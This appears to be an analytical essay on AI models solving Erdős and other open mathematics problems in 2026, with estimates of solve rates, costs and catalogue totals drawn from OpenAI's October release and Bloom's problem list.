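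Within a day, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved five of the ten results with Claude Fable, a model from the rival company Anthropic, using a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Alpöge's list, which covers the fourth to eighth results in OpenAI's announcement. The two results on Erdős problems were the ninth and tenth, so Fable had not reproduced them. But the five it did prove show that a problem can stay open after a model capable of solving it exists, because nobody has tried the model on it. Alpöge did know that these ten problems had solutions within a model's reach, which someone choosing from a list of open problems would not know.

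### The October release

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 papers in 372 groups, one for each problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. These problems came from across mathematics, not just Bloom's catalogue.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, analysed the release four days later. Their percentages translate into the following approximate solve rates.

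| Result | Number of problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial solution | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last rate is not far above the 2.5% for AlphaProof Nexus, although the model was much stronger. The problems were different and on the whole more prominent, so comparing the two rates reveals little about how much the technology had improved. But a low solve rate can still include very strong results. The 372 include a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a famous question left over from David Hilbert's 1900 list.

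People contributed less to these results than to the August ones. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent generated almost all of them from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

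Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the whole effort cost about $1,100 to $10,800 per result. On similar assumptions, the nine Erdős statements each cost an amount near the top of that range.

OpenAI published nothing from about 3,600 attempts, and released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the successes. Tsoukalas and colleagues revealed more about failure than OpenAI did by briefly describing unfinished sketches, even though they had far fewer failures to report.

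OpenAI gave no separate total for Erdős problems, but the release supplied many of the 17 solutions known by 29 October for Bloom's benchmark.

### The catalogue's totals

In August the catalogue had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, reports 576 resolved and 645 open or unresolved on 17 October. At first sight, only seven problems had left the open list in more than two months.

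The two counts use different categories, however. Willems counts a problem as unresolved if mathematicians have shown that the usual axioms cannot prove it, cannot disprove it, or can do neither. Bloom's site colours such problems green, for solved. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a contributor to Formal Conjectures explained in February that red, for open, covers three labels: "open", "verifiable" and "falsifiable". A fourth label, "decidable", means that a finite computation would settle the question. The contributor first grouped decidable problems with the solved ones, then noticed one that was red.

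Regrouping the October figures in the site's way gives the last row of this table.

| Date in 2026 | Open | Solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 685 | | |
| August | 652 | 565 | 1,217 |
| 17 October, Willems's grouping | 645 | 576 | 1,221 |
| 17 October, the site's grouping | 625 or 633 | 596 or 588 | 1,221 |

The higher count of open problems includes the eight decidable ones. On this basis, the open list shrank by 19–27 problems (3–4%) between August and mid-October.

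These labels also take time to reflect new solutions. Five of the problems that Willems counts as unresolved already had a recorded solution in Lean, and the snapshot dates from only 11 days after OpenAI's October release.

### How many of the 344 have since been settled

An exact answer would require checking every Erdős statement that was open in Formal Conjectures in early February against the proofs published since, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The labels on Bloom's site are no substitute, because they describe whole problems rather than parts, such as the two parts of problem 12 that AlphaProof Nexus settled.

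By a rough estimate from the catalogue, between 60 and 176 of the 685 problems that had one of the three open labels in February had left the open list by 17 October, leaving aside any problems that Bloom removed or reopened. On that date 625 problems had an open label, a net fall of 60. More than 60 left the list if Bloom added open problems in the meantime, since each addition offsets one departure in the net figure. He added at most 116 after February, because the catalogue grew from 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025 to 1,221 a year later.

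AlphaProof Nexus helped to settle five of the problems that left the list. Of the other 680 problems, 55 to 171 (8–25%) left the list. If the same share holds for the 344 statements, people and models had settled about 28 to 87 of them by mid-October.

This range depends on the assumption that statements in Formal Conjectures were about as likely to be settled as other Erdős problems. They may have been more likely, because AI provers can attempt them directly, or less likely, because a hard problem with several parts counts several times. A few problems may have moved from "open" to a label such as "decidable" without being solved, which would make the estimate too high, but the delay in updating labels makes it too low.

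Bloom's benchmark offers a partial check, because Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of its 68 conjectures from Formal Conjectures. If the 17 solutions were spread evenly, 12 or 13 of them were for statements in the repository, and most of those statements were probably among the 344. That would be a substantial part of the total from one small group of very hard problems. The number could be much lower, because nearly all 17 solutions could in principle belong to the 18 conjectures from elsewhere. In either case, at least 33 of the 50 were still unsolved on 29 October.

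So at least three-quarters of the 344 were probably still open five months after the paper appeared. Newer models had not necessarily tried them all, and outsiders cannot tell from OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempts which of the 344 it included.

The hard problems seem to have been solved faster than the rest. By the end of October, 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures (a quarter) had been solved, while the whole open list had shrunk by at most 4% by the middle of the month. Under the site's grouping, at most 31 more problems were listed as solved than in August. If these included all 17 from the benchmark, at most 14 of the nearly 600 other open problems could have been solved. Some of this gap may come from the difference in dates and from delays in updating the site's labels. The rest probably reflects attention, because a company that wants to show what its model can do has more reason to try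 a famous problem than a minor one. Obscure problems had an advantage in May, but by October some may have stayed open because they got less attention.

### How people read the 2.5%

Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that "even most Erdős problems remain out of reach ..." The claim about Erdős problems was a fair description of their agent, and it is consistent with how slowly the number of open problems has fallen. But an unsolved problem is evidence only about the systems that have attempted it, and the August and October results came from much stronger models.

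The second half has held up less well, because it assumes that models would solve theory-heavy problems after most Erdős problems. OpenAI's unit distance proof, announced the day before, used deep existing theory. Its October proof about equations in fractions runs to 62 pages and depends on two other new results from the same release. Models were producing work like this while hundreds of Erdős problems with short, elementary statements stayed open, so they have not solved problems in order of how much theory is involved.

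They also predicted that the full-featured agent's advantage on the hardest problems might shrink as language models improved. The October release supports that prediction, since almost all of it came from one agent and one prompt.

*Science* published the paper on 8 October with a more enthusiastic commentary, which declared that the era of AI for research-level mathematics had arrived, according to 张 (2026), in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级别数学问题*. That was clearly true by then, but the best evidence was OpenAI's release two days earlier, and the nine solutions alone would have been weak evidence. When the unit distance proof appeared in May, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes the remark from Scientific American. By that standard, none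 of the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems was of much interest.

Mathematicians who doubted whether the catalogue should serve as a benchmark were thinking of an episode in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had only found published solutions that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. The objection that a problem listed as open may already have a published solution hardly applies to the results on problems 90, 146, 180 and 183, which specialists knew to be open.

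The other objection, that the problems are too unequal to count together, looks stronger than it did in May. In August, Bloom judged three to five AI solutions to be of his benchmark's standard. He did not name them, but problems 90, 146, 180 and 183 would account for nearly all of them, which leaves little or no room for the nine that AlphaProof Nexus solved. A count that gives problem 90 the same weight as a side question from problem 138 misses this difference. It would also have changed little between August and mid-October, when models were making their most important advances.

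Some people who used to solve these problems have stopped. Alon, who estimates he has settled a few dozen in his career, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point in trying now that AI had started to solve them. Tao has also withdrawn from the community around Bloom's site to concentrate on other work. With fewer specialists looking at the remaining problems, how long each one stays open will depend more on whether someone gives it to a model.
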